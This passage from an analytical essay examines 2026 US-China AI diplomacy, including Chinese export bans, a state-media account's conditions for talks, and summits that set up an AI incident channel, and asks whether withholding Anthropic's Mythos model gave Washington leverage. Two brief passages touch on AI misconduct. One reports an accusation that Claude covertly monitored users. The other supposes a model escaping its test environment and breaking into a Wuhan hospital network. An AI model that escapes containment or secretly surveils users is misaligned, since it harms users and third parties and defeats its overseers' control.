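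The listing stops Chinese exporters from sending these companies anything with both civilian and military uses. Sadden (2026), writing for S&P Global, says this covers rare earths, related magnets, lithium and graphite, and is effectively a full ban. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) adds that the restriction applies to suppliers in every country. For example, a trading house in Osaka would break Chinese law by selling Chinese magnets to MP Materials. Exporters can ask the ministry for an exception, which gives Beijing something to offer later.

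That is closer to leverage than anything Washington or Anthropic had with Mythos, because China is the dominant supplier, nobody can replace it quickly, and the ministry that imposed the ban can also lift it. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) told reporters on 25 June that the ban was a response to the Pentagon's decision to add Chinese firms to its list of "Chinese military companies".

The same listing would do little to Anthropic, which sells a service over the internet and doesn't make magnets. It might cause trouble if Anthropic bought servers or power equipment containing controlled Chinese parts. Beijing would probably have to target Anthropic's suppliers and investors to hurt the company seriously. Targeting Amazon, for instance, would also hurt Chinese merchants, who do a lot of business with it.

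Bloomberg's sources said that Beijing might add American AI companies to a restricted list. That threat was more serious for companies with Chinese customers or suppliers than for Anthropic. Beijing could still use a listing as a public rebuke, which might matter to officials preparing for a summit.

### China's conditions for talks

Reuters reported on 21 July that the US and Chinese governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was winning the AI race. That explanation flatters China. Who asked also matters because a government that badly wants talks has less leverage over one that can wait.

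But in July Chinese officials were still asking for clarity on the agenda for the talks, partly so they could decide whom to send, according to a Bloomberg story of 31 August in the Deccan Chronicle.

On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, the account tied to state television, said that before any "substantive" discussions, the United States must prove that its own AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It called for both governments to decide together which AI risks are real security threats and which are ordinary competition. The post, titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", accused Claude of covertly monitoring users, a complaint that followed the discovery of hidden code in Claude Code. It also accused the US government of having "repeatedly retreated" from guarding the boundaries of AI safety.

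The conditions Bloomberg reported don't include access to Mythos. The omission is telling because the post was mostly about Anthropic, and its author could have asked for access. Yuyuantantian instead wanted supervision of American companies. That makes sense if Beijing's main worry is an American attack, since audits might show what a model can do and who is using it.

The Commerce Ministry's September reply to Amodei's essay was just as hostile. These statements give no sign that being refused access to Mythos made Beijing more accommodating towards Anthropic.

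Beijing held AI talks anyway, three weeks after Yuyuantantian's post. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The official account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and has only one sentence on AI, which gives no details.

There was no public sign that Washington had met the conditions. Beijing may have dropped them, which would be a small concession. Or it may not have considered the New York talks "substantive", or may never have adopted the conditions as its own. Governments use accounts like Yuyuantantian partly because they can ignore what those accounts say.

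### What the Washington summit produced

After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the White House and the Chinese government each published a list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each list says about AI, and the two statements nearly match.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
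| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "artificial". The term usually means AI far more capable than any human, and some reports gave the impression that the leaders had set up a hotline about that kind of AI. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

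The channel could be useful. If a model that an American company was testing got out of its test environment and broke into a hospital network in Wuhan, Chinese officials might take this for an American attack, and a quick call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December could matter to China, but it's hard to say whether a discovery is an "incident" when nobody has attacked anything.

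Berkowitz reports that in the meetings before the summit Bessent concentrated on creating the channel, so the United States got something it wanted. What Beijing gave up is less clear. Both governments have to answer when the other calls, but neither promised to limit a model, open a laboratory to inspectors or stop its companies from copying the other's models. Neither the Chinese list nor the White House's AI passage mentions access to Mythos.

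Most of the recognisable bargaining was over trade. ChinaTechNews reported in *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) that the two countries agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought that, despite the lack of major breakthroughs at the summit, the new working groups were important because they could stop disputes from escalating.

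### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with energy and farm products. The account doesn't mention access to American models or whether the round of AI talks due that month had taken place.

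BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) was more definite, reporting that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. If Beijing had accepted real limits on its models, this would be the best candidate for a concession in the whole sequence. But BigGo gives no terms, and Xinhua doesn't use the phrase or describe any such limits. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump told the APEC meeting he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. He could still have accepted a few rules with China alone, but until somebody publishes them there is no way to tell whether Beijing gave up anything.

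Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Chips were probably what Beijing most wanted in AI, but the published accounts don't mention any terms the Americans offered for easing the restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, with the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

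### Other reasons Beijing had to talk

Trade gave Beijing a reason to be agreeable at all three summits. The tariff truce was due to expire in January 2027, and BigGo reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the tariff deal as still unfinished after that meeting. A government trying to preserve the truce has good reason to accept a phone line and some meetings about AI, whether or not Anthropic will sell it Mythos.

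Taiwan matters more to Beijing than either. Before the May summit, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who has advised the Foreign Ministry, told NDTV that the visit was most likely to be disrupted if Trump failed to address China's core concerns. "First and foremost, that means Taiwan," he said, and singled out American arms sales to the island. According to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States doesn't support Taiwanese independence. Xi would surely have valued that statement more than access to a model that Chinese labs had nearly matched.

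China also had its own reasons to worry about AI safety. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that the government had created a working group on technical standards for AI safety and security a couple of months earlier. Beijing was therefore probably already preparing the group when Anthropic announced Mythos. Its leader, Zhou Bowen, heads the Shanghai AI Lab, which takes safety more seriously than most Chinese organisations.

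Mythos may well have made Chinese officials take the talks more seriously, but that would be an effect of the model's existence rather than of being refused access. Even with access, they would have feared an American attack and so had reason to want a dialogue and an incident channel. The refusal more clearly encouraged Chinese companies to build substitutes. Zhou Hongyi of 360, for example, argued that China needed its own Mythos.

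Chris McGuire's argument that Beijing will negotiate when it sees a wide and growing American lead is harder to dismiss, but the dates also fit the view that near-equals find it easier to make deals. The two sides first announced new channels in May, when the American lead in hacking was most obvious, so the shock in the spring may have led Beijing to negotiate. But by the time they agreed on the AI dialogue in September, Beijing had nearly caught up. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, and American testers put the gap at about four months.

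Beijing's agreement to the dialogue is weak evidence that the refusal gave Washington leverage, because Beijing might easily have agreed without it. If Beijing had an 80% chance of agreeing with leverage and a 60% chance without it, learning that it agreed would raise a reader's confidence in leverage from 50% to only 57%. These percentages are invented, but the evidence is weak whenever the two chances are close together.

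A crackdown on the Chinese resellers who supply fake Claude accounts would be much stronger evidence of leverage. Beijing has little reason of its own to order one, so the chances might be 20% with leverage and 2% without, and seeing it happen would raise the same 50% estimate to about 91%. Anthropic would very much like such a crackdown. Instead, the Commerce Ministry rejected the distillation accusations in July, and Anthropic made new and larger ones in September.

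He Lifeng and Bessent discussed tariffs and AI at the same meetings, so either could have made a private offer involving Mythos that neither government mentioned afterwards. China could still make a concession later, and a Chinese official who had already softened a position because of Mythos would be unlikely to admit it. But by the month of the Shenzhen meeting, an offer of access was worth less, because a Chinese bank could download Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking Anthropic or conceding anything to Washington.
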